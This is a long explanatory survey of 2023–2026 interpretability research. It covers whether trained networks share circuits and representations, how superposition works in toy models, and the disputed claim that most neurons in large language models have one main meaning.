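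This is about as complete as an explanation of a trained network gets, but it took a lot of manual work on a tiny network with a task whose mathematics is well known. *Beyond Neural Collapse* describes the circle as a robust regularity and lists seven studies that found it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that even a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images, learned periodic features and combined them with trigonometric identities when it had to add numbers shown as pictures.

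### One algorithm with different parts

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third (and some further conditions, such as that one can undo every combination). Another is the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues asked whether networks compute these combinations in the same way for every group.

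Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ of a group, so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements. Such an assignment is a representation, and every finite group has a limited list of basic ones. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with one representation for each frequency. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, and score each candidate $c$ by

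$$\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The score is largest when $c = ab$, because the two matrices then cancel. For rotations it equals $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is twice the score in Nanda's network.

They trained transformers and simpler networks on seven groups, with four random seeds for each, and trained a further 50 networks on shuffles of five objects. By their analysis, all the networks used this algorithm, but the representations they learned varied from seed to seed. Most of the 50 networks learned a simple representation that records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one. Some learned others as well, but none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

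Chughtai and colleagues concluded that weak universality holds on these tasks but strong universality does not. Networks share the general principle, but the particular features that implement it are somewhat arbitrary. They suggested that a "periodic table" of features might still exist for real tasks, with each network learning some of them. This would help interpretability because researchers would need to identify each feature only once.

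However, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on shuffles of five objects and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial even-or-odd case, but they did find neurons that sort shuffles into subsets. For instance, one kind of neuron helps the network compute whether the combined shuffle puts a given object in a given place. There are 25 such questions for five objects, and the answers together identify which of the 120 shuffles it is.

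They tested this on 128 networks. Their account predicts that these neurons signal by whether their two inputs sum to exactly zero, so the size of the sum matters but its sign does not. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which treats positive and negative sums alike, should therefore help. It lowered the loss while accuracy stayed perfect, and they pointed out that the matrix account does not predict this.

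Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconciled the two accounts. The matrices described by Chughtai and colleagues shuffle a small fixed set of vectors among themselves, and the networks learn those vectors. Wu and colleagues also turned their explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. For 45% of the networks they trained on shuffles of five objects, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, and it ran three times faster than trying every input. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

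Two competent teams studied nearly identical networks, on a task whose mathematics is completely known, and described different circuits. This is a problem for any claim that circuits do or do not recur across networks. Researchers who report different circuits in two networks may have described the same circuit in two ways, and those who report the same circuit may have missed a real difference.

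### The Clock and the Pizza

Something similar happened with modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some did not use the algorithm above, which they called the Clock. These networks placed numbers on a circle as usual, but then took the midpoint between the two numbers, $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$, instead of adding their angles:

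$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\!\bigl(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\bigr)\Bigl(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Bigr)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in, hence the name Pizza. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock requires multiplication. The resulting score for a candidate $c$ is

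$$\bigl|\cos\bigl(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\bigr)\bigr|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor distinguishes the two algorithms. In the example modulo 7, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2, and the Clock scores that answer at 1.00 for both sums. The Pizza scores it at 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

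They also found that the type of attention and the network's width determine which algorithm it learns. They varied a setting that blends ordinary attention, in which the network decides how much weight each input gets, with constant attention, which treats all inputs alike. Networks close to the constant end mostly learned the Pizza, and those close to the ordinary end learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp switch between them. In wider networks, the switch happened closer to the ordinary end. All these networks trained on the same data and reached perfect accuracy.

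Many networks learned neither algorithm cleanly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Their test for circles was strict, so some of the rest may have come close, but others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. The studies that suggest circles are typical may have mostly analysed the kinds of network that produce them.

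A group at McGill University and elsewhere has disputed the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, started from an earlier finding that, before ReLU, a neuron in the first layer computes approximately

$$\cos(w_ka+\phi_L) + \cos(w_kb+\phi_R),$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are constants that differ between neurons. They proved that if the two constants are equal in every neuron, the neurons that share a frequency together trace out the disc of the Pizza. If the constants are unrelated, they trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the Clock. They then downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In both, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation among the neurons of a given frequency, and the shape was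 the same disc.

This is strong evidence that those two networks differ less than Zhong and colleagues believed, at least in their first layer of neurons. But the theorem assumes that neurons have this wave-like form, so by itself it does not cover networks that arrange numbers along lines.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that all these networks follow one template. Each network uses a handful of frequencies, has neurons for each frequency that respond to answers near the right one, and adds up the results. The two papers share most of their authors, so they do not confirm each other independently. The template is also quite abstract, which makes it easier for different networks to fit. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard search algorithm that programmers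 can write with different data structures, and they allow that very different circuits could carry it out.

Their theorem helps explain why networks agree on the template but differ in the details. For addition modulo 113, its formula implies that six frequencies picked at random have at least a 90% chance of being good enough, meaning that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a tenth of its own score. (Nanda's network used five.) Since almost any handful works, the task does little to determine which ones a network learns. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. But one type of network, with a single hidden layer and no learned table for its inputs, learns every available frequency, which is 29 when the modulus is 59. Networks of different designs therefore learn noticeably different sets of features even on this task.

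### Curves, edges and GPT-2 neurons

Small networks that learn arithmetic may be a poor guide to networks that learn from photographs or text, where some features are far more useful than others. Vision models provide the best examples of the same features appearing in different networks. Their early layers detect edges. Chughtai and colleagues recount that Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in the early layers of many models. Olah and colleagues also found high-low frequency detectors, which respond where a finely textured area meets a smooth one. Analogous circuits built these detectors in different models.

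This is evidence for both shared features and shared circuits, and it fits the idea that training builds parts that are useful on their own. Almost any photograph contains edges and curves, so any network that classifies photographs gains from detecting them. But networks do not necessarily share features in later layers, where the options are much more varied. Researchers have compared only a few families of detectors this closely, and those are probably the easiest to recognise.

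*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five versions of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, each trained from different random weights. Across 100 million tokens of text, between 1% and 5% of neurons in one model had counterparts in the others that were consistently active on the same words. These neurons usually had a clear meaning, with some responding to words that start with a particular letter and others to a position in the text.

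This suggests that the neurons people can understand are unusually likely to recur, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse interpretations. But at least 95% of neurons had no such counterpart, so matching single neurons would carry over only a small part of what someone learned about one model. Features may recur more often than neurons do. If networks store features as directions across many neurons, two networks could represent the same features without having any matching neurons. Researchers can look for these directions with sparse autoencoders, though the autoencoders often find different features when retrained with a new seed.

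### Do better models converge on one geometry?

The broadest claim about recurrence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argue that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even when the models have different architectures or when one learns from images and another from text. They suggest this happens because the models all approximate the same underlying reality.

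One way to measure this is to give two models the same items, for instance photographs for a vision model and their captions for a language model. For each item $x$, one lists its $k$ nearest neighbours according to each model, $N_1(x)$ and $N_2(x)$, and computes the overlap

$$\frac{|N_1(x)\cap N_2(x)|}{k},$$

averaged over all items. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models grew as the language models improved, up to about 0.16. With ten neighbours among roughly a thousand items, chance would give about 0.01, so the models agree far more than chance. But they still disagree about more than eight of every ten neighbours.

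Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the distances at once. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row for each item and every column shifted to average zero, then in its simplest form

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It equals 1 when one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's. A perfect score therefore leaves open whether the two models have any neurons in common.

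Since then, several groups have tested the hypothesis, with conflicting results. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found that larger models get higher similarity scores partly for reasons unrelated to convergence. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match also inflates the scores. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which items correspond to which, to see how high the scores would be by chance. After the correction, the trend toward greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures, but survived for neighbour overlap. Larger models are more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

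Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend, because of how it adjusts for taking the best score over many layers. They consider it an open question whether models converge globally.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a different objection. It compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar their internal representations are. The CKA between untrained models was 0.864, but between trained models it was only 0.612. Much of the similarity between models therefore comes from their shared architecture, and training made them less alike by this measure. After training, the remaining similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input before the model settles on an answer, and it was greatest on hard problems,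 where the models' reasoning failed.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, while noting that there is no consensus on what models are converging to. This seems too confident about global geometry, given the dispute over how to correct the scores, but reasonable for neighbour overlap, where the trend has survived the correction that removed the others. Even so, neighbour overlap is of limited use to interpretability. If two models both place a photo of a spaniel closest to a photo of a terrier, nobody yet knows which features either model used to do so, or what it does with them next.

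### Same output, different insides

Some of the evidence against universality comes from networks that behave almost identically. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so any hidden neuron's activity across the picture can be displayed as an image.

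Kumar and colleagues started with networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors had evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. They then trained other networks by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced nearly identical pictures but represented them differently. The evolved networks had tidy parts that corresponded to parts of the picture, and changing a single weight could, for example, open the mouth of a skull. In the trained networks, many neurons held fragments of the picture with no clear role, and changing a weight tended to distort several things at once. They called what they found in the trained networks a "fractured entangled representation", fractured because the network splits up what should be one piece of information, and entangled because it mixes things that should be separate.

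This is a serious challenge to the hope that a network with the right behaviour must have sensible parts inside. It is weaker evidence on whether separately trained networks resemble each other, because it compares gradient descent with a quite different process. It may also exaggerate the problem, because a network that only has to reproduce one picture of a face benefits little from representing its symmetry, whereas a language model that has to handle billions of sentences benefits a lot from general rules. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same defect, but their experiments don't establish this.

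In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. They grouped the answers in two ways, by meaning and by the internal features that contributed to them. Groups that were clear by one criterion were often muddled by the other, so answers with the same meaning could depend on different features. All the answers came from one model, so this is not direct evidence about separately trained networks. But it makes comparing networks harder, because if researchers find different circuits behind the same answer in two models, both models may contain both circuits.

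## Does one neuron have one meaning?

To compare networks piece by piece, researchers need pieces whose meaning they can identify. The single neuron is the obvious candidate because a network comes already divided into neurons. If each neuron stood for one thing, researchers could find a network's parts by listing its neurons. For several years, most researchers in the field believed that this would not work, especially for language models. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped persuade them, argued that they had misread the evidence.

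### The cat and car neuron

The best-known evidence that one neuron can have several meanings is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues found responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The problem looked worse in language models, where one neuron in a small model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

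Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. Suppose a later neuron has a strong positive weight from 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars. The later neuron might use the cat response to recognise pets, the car response to recognise traffic, or both. If it takes input from ten neurons with two meanings each, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to choose one meaning for each, and you can't tell from the weights which is right.

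Superposition would explain why such neurons exist. There are more things worth detecting than a network has neurons, and most of them are absent from any one picture or sentence. Several features can therefore share neurons, as long as they rarely occur together. On this view, 4e:55 reflects an efficient use of limited neurons, and single neurons are the wrong unit to study.

### Five features in two dimensions

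In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small networks can learn to do this. The network in *Toy Models of Superposition* receives a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths, squeezes it into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, and tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction $W_i$ in which the network stores feature $i$. Training minimises

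$$L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Multiplying out the first equation gives

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\|W_i\|^2x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Bigr).$$

The sum in the middle is interference, the amount that other features contribute to the reading of feature $i$. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but $m$ dimensions allow at most $m$ such directions.

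A network could represent five features in two dimensions, such as dog, apple, heart, boat and lamp, by arranging their directions in that order around a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. For simplicity, each feature here is either present (1) or absent (0). If every direction has squared length 1.447 and every $b_i$ is −0.447, a present feature contributes 1.447 to its own reading, 0.447 to each neighbour's and −1.171 to each of the other two. The table shows what the network recovers.

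| Present | Dog | Apple | Heart | Boat | Lamp | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and apple | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Dog and heart | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly, because $b$ cancels its neighbours' readings and ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. When two neighbours are active together, it recovers both too strongly. When dog and heart, which are not neighbours, are active together, it misses both and outputs a faint apple. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) uses this confusion to explain the idea to general readers.

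Sparsity makes these collisions cheap. If each feature is present with a small probability $p$, the chance that two of the five coincide is about $10p^2$, and the average error when they do is 1.3, so the expected error is about $13p^2$. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each, store them perfectly, and guess the average for the other three, which costs $3p(1-p)$. Counting the rarer cases of three or more features together gives these totals:

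| Chance that each feature is present | All five share two dimensions | Two features only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0013 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 1.51 | 0.75 |

Sharing is 23 times better for features that appear 1% of the time, about equal at 25%, and worse beyond that. Elhage and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they trained networks with two dimensions on five features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature appeared 20% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 10% it stored all five in a pentagon.

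Now look at the two hidden units, which are what a researcher studying single neurons would see. With the dog direction pointing along the first unit, they respond like this:

| Hidden unit | Dog | Apple | Heart | Boat | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.20 | 0.37 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0 | 1.14 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.14 |

Both units are polysemantic, although the network treats the five features separately. These units have no ReLU of their own, so their orientation is arbitrary, but Elhage and colleagues also found polysemantic units in a toy network with ReLU neurons.

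This shows that superposition is a good solution when features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions, but not that these conditions hold in a language model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that researchers working on toy models have said their best validation is agreement with the polysemanticity seen in real networks. The case for superposition therefore depends heavily on neurons like 4e:55 really being mixtures.

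Even a neuron that really responds to several features would not prove superposition. Two features in two dimensions can be at right angles to each other but at 45° to both neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the layer has enough dimensions for both and they do not interfere. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. The others are features that the network represents nonlinearly, and representations that it composes without any separate features. It is safer to infer polysemantic neurons from superposition. If a layer really holds more features than it has neurons, at least some neurons must respond to more than one of them. Finding that every neuron in a network responds to only one feature would therefore be strong evidence against superposition in its neurons.

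Direct searches in language models initially gave mixed results. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a property of the text from only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, the network probably has a dedicated neuron for that property, while needing many suggests the property is spread out. The paper reported clean examples of both.

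### Asking GPT-4 what neurons mean

In the same year, a team at OpenAI, including Cammarata, tried to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. That is too many to read by hand, so they used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The procedure had three steps for each neuron.

1. GPT-4 read passages on which the neuron was very active, marked with its activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
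2. GPT-4 then saw only the description, and guessed how active the neuron would be on each token of some other passages.
3. The score was the correlation between the guesses $s$ and the real activations $a$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,a)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_a},$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$ are their standard deviations. A description that predicts the activations perfectly, up to a rescaling, scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

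Only 1.7% of the neurons had a description scoring at least 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half of the variance. This share is generous because the test passages included ones that strongly activated the neuron. It was much smaller when the test used only random passages.

The 1.7% depends on every step of the test, though many people took it as a measure of how few neurons are understandable. A neuron with one clear meaning gets a low score if GPT-4 misses the pattern, describes it badly, or describes it well and then guesses the activations badly. A polysemantic neuron gets a low score too, and the number doesn't distinguish these cases. The score also doesn't measure what the neuron does to later layers, because the test only concerns when it is active. So the 2023 result is good evidence that GPT-4 could not explain most of GPT-2 XL's neurons in this way, but much weaker evidence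 about the neurons themselves.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Cammarata published an essay with this title on 15 October 2026, after moving to Goodfire, an interpretability company. He claims that most neurons in large models have one central meaning, and that the classic evidence for superposition comes from looking at neurons badly.

He began with 4e:55. He looked again at the pictures that excite it, asked what single thing they might have in common, and within seconds concluded that it detects V shapes. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), it responds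 to the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this type, each responding to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

The V shape is a much better explanation than "cats and cars", because it covers cases that nobody relied on when forming the old description, including what the neuron ignores. It isn't obvious how the cat legs fit, though a pair of legs can also form a V. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. That is a weaker claim than calling it simply a V detector. A later layer may still need other neurons to distinguish cats from cars.

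Explaining neurons in language models takes a further idea, because some respond to things that share no visible pattern. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch sprouting smaller branches. The neuron's meanings look arbitrary as a finished list, but each follows naturally from the one before.

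Gradient descent plausibly works this way because it can build up related meanings in small, useful steps, like the staircases in the theory of learning. A neuron that responds to "iy" is already active on "diy", so a small change to its weights can make it respond to that word in particular. Later layers then learn to use its activation to predict the kind of text that surrounds home repairs. After that, making the neuron active on "do it yourself" as well lowers the loss immediately, because the later layers already respond correctly. Making it active on unrelated text, such as Korean, would raise the loss, because later layers would treat that text as if it were about home repairs unless other neurons corrected them.

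Recursive generalization and superposition are therefore nearly opposite explanations of why one neuron has several meanings. Under recursive generalization, the meanings share a neuron because the network can treat them alike, whereas under superposition they share it because they are unrelated and seldom occur together. One could tell the two apart by checking whether a neuron's meanings appear one after another in models saved during training, and whether later layers respond to them in the same way.

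Cammarata lists other ways a clean neuron can look polysemantic. The tools for viewing it may be poor, or the person or model describing it may have settled for a bad description. The network may also have learned badly because of its architecture or training data. He found a neuron in a leading language model that was active mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and strings of apparently random characters. The strings were encoded web addresses that contained "pr" words when he decoded them, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". He also thinks researchers are too quick to expect neurons to represent nouns. One neuron he describes, which would be easy to dismiss as noise, tracks the righteous feeling of having bought a cheap product that works better than the expensive one.

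*The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, quotes him as saying that he now thinks of neurons "more as control flow", that is, as switches that let some information through to a part of the network and block the rest. On this view, a neuron's meaning lies in its function, and a neuron that opens the same pathway for foxes and sports cars has one function, even though its triggers seem unrelated.

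Cammarata used current AI tools to audit how many neurons have one main meaning. He treated each neuron's two poles, its positive and negative activations, as separate units, which makes sense for a model such as Qwen3-32B because its neurons can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. He estimated that about 90% of Qwen3-32B's neuron poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he could not yet explain 2% to 4%. In GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, which he promised to cover in a companion paper.

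If these numbers are right, much of the work of locating a network's parts is already done. Cammarata also thinks that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that explaining each neuron makes the others easier to explain.

### What counts as one meaning?

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He mainly objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of Cammarata's own examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that explaining neurons one at a time would reveal what combinations of them do.

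The disagreement over "iy" and "do it yourself" is partly about terminology. Cammarata counts them as one meaning with an offshoot, and a stricter judge would count two. But it also matters in practice, because someone who used the neuron to monitor a model for mentions of "diy" would get false alarms from unrelated words containing "iy". Knowing that the meanings have a common origin helps explain the neuron and may help predict its other offshoots, but it doesn't make the neuron a more precise detector.

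The percentages also depend heavily on the definition of one main job. The network with two hidden units and five features is in superposition by construction, and its units have four poles between them. If a pole has one main job when its strongest feature is at least 1.5 times as strong as its next, three of the four poles (75%) pass, with dog, apple and lamp as their main jobs. Only the pole shared by heart and boat fails. If the strongest feature must be twice as strong, just one pole (25%) passes. This doesn't show that Cammarata's audits made the mistake of counting such units as clean, since real neurons could be much cleaner than these. But "one main job, often with small offshoots" is compatible with superposition, unless one also checks the weaker responses and finds that they are related to the main one. Head Topics notes that the audit figures depend on thresholds.

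Judging whether responses are related is hard because people are good at finding connections. *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's view with an invented neuron that responds to things such as red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. These look unrelated, but Italy produces all of them. But a long enough list of objects always has something in common, and a person or language model told to look for one concept will usually find one. The explanation is useful if it predicts something new, for instance that the neuron will respond to Italian spectacles and ignore Japanese warships.

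Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who studies how to test such explanations, objected that the essay offered no rigorous evaluation of this sort. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, cite a 2023 study in which Huang, Potts and others found errors in machine-written descriptions of neurons, both about when the neurons are active and about what they cause. Such evaluation matters because a description can sound convincing to a reader who sees only the neuron's strongest examples and still be wrong in both ways.

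The jump from 1.7% to 90% impressed many people, but as Mowshowitz points out, it does not compare like with like.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Standard | Description predicts activations with a correlation of at least 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, often with small offshoots |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

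The two GPT-2 XL audits studied the same model but used different standards and tools. Better tools surely account for some of the difference in results, given how much language models have improved since GPT-4, but nobody can say how much without scoring the new descriptions in the old way. A bigger audit would not help with this, because the sample of 500 already has a sampling error of only about four percentage points. Counting poles separately also makes Qwen3-32B look cleaner, because a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative has two clean poles but would count as polysemantic if judged as a whole.

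In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) sets out how to turn such judgements into measurements. A reading of a neuron depends on which inputs the researcher shows it, so the researcher should declare the population those inputs come from. They should also report how much the reading changes when they draw new inputs from the same population, check that the reading comes from the model and not from the inputs alone, and, when following a model through training, give the smallest change they can detect. Wilam argues that researchers currently leave this information out when they report readings of neurons. He takes no side on whether neurons are the right unit.

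His own method, which he applied to a programming model called OpenCoder-1.5B, shows how much care this involves. To find the neurons for Python's `for` loop, he generated three sets of prompts. Set A contains real `for` loops, set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as inside a comment, and set C is ordinary code. He expresses each activation $x$ in units of the neuron's usual variation,

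$$z = \frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position. The neuron's response to loops is its average $z$ on set A minus its average on set B. He then repeats everything with freshly drawn prompts to see how much the answer moves. Of the 188 Python constructs that he built prompts for, 19 failed the basic checks that separate a real response from an artefact. Using a cruder baseline changed which neurons came out as responding to a construct. If that can happen with something as well defined as a `for` loop, it can presumably happen with a sense of righteousness about a bargain.

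Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audits preliminary. In November he and colleagues published *Neurons as an interpretable basis*, which studies another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. According to Shilov and colleagues, it gives short descriptions that predict and simulate a neuron's strong activations. This partly answers Potts's objection but leaves the question open for weak activations, where superposition would be hardest to detect.

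Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK, and its *intentional design* describes developing technology to steer how models train. Readable neurons would make that business easier and more valuable, which is a reason to want evaluations from people outside the company. The essay's examples can still be checked. Anyone can look at 4e:55, since InceptionV1 is public.

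### What neuron studies found in November 2026

Several studies appeared within weeks of the essay, and they give a more mixed picture. None of the independent ones repeats Cammarata's audit.

Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, studied Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 1.1 million neurons. He looked for neurons that carry abstract patterns, such as the tipping point, separately from subjects such as ecology or politics. He asked the model to name the pattern and the subject of a text, then silenced a set of neurons and asked again. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, the model still recognised that a text was about politics but no longer named the pattern. Silencing the politics neurons had the reverse effect, and silencing the same number of random neurons did not change the answers. Each set contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, or about 4% of the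 model's neurons.

Nordfors concludes that a neuron is "rarely a detector of one single thing". Most neurons in his maps contribute to several patterns, subjects and languages, which he attributes to superposition. His evidence depends on his method more than it seems to, because he chose those three categories in advance and does not say how he built the maps. His most specialised example could even support Cammarata. Neuron 13,501 in layer 22 responds mainly to tipping points, and a little to ecology, thermodynamics and collective behaviour, subjects where tipping points often come up. Nordfors counts this as a mix of a pattern and several subjects, but Cammarata would count it as one main function with related offshoots.

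Shilov and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped the neurons that kept appearing together. They then tested the groups on new prompts by ablating, or removing, neurons. They counted a group as explaining a layer's contribution if the prediction changed substantially when they removed the group, but not when they kept it and removed almost every other neuron in that layer.

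One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured how much removing neurons changed the model's predicted probabilities for the next word, using the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they change more. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four others that are active on nearly everything gave only 0.053.

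These six neurons have a very clear job, yet no one of them is essential. Removing any single neuron left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six. The strongest neuron alone kept the divergence to 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were missing, but the other five compensated when it was removed. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Someone who tested the strongest neuron by deleting it would wrongly conclude that it does nothing. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

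Many of the groups are also easier to understand by what they do to the output than by what they respond to. Two neurons in layer 29, for example, make the word "fraction" less likely. A language model that sorted the groups by function put 42.3% under completing common phrases and 19.5% under suppressing particular tokens. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad. Still, the results fit Cammarata's suggestion to ask what a neuron does to the flow of information. An audit that looks only at which inputs activate a neuron would miss these effects.

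The groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. This is far below 90%, but both figures can be true because a neuron can have one clear role on a prompt where the answer depends on thousands of neurons at once, and the method misses any computation that spans several positions in the text. So far, then, small groups of readable neurons account for a modest part of what the model does.

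The most direct test of whether single units are special comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. Across 12 language models, they matched each unit in one model to the most similar unit in another, using one set of sentences to find the match and a different set to measure the correlation. They then repeated this after randomly rotating the first model's activations, which mixes the units together but preserves distances. If single units were arbitrary, the rotation would not affect how well they matched.

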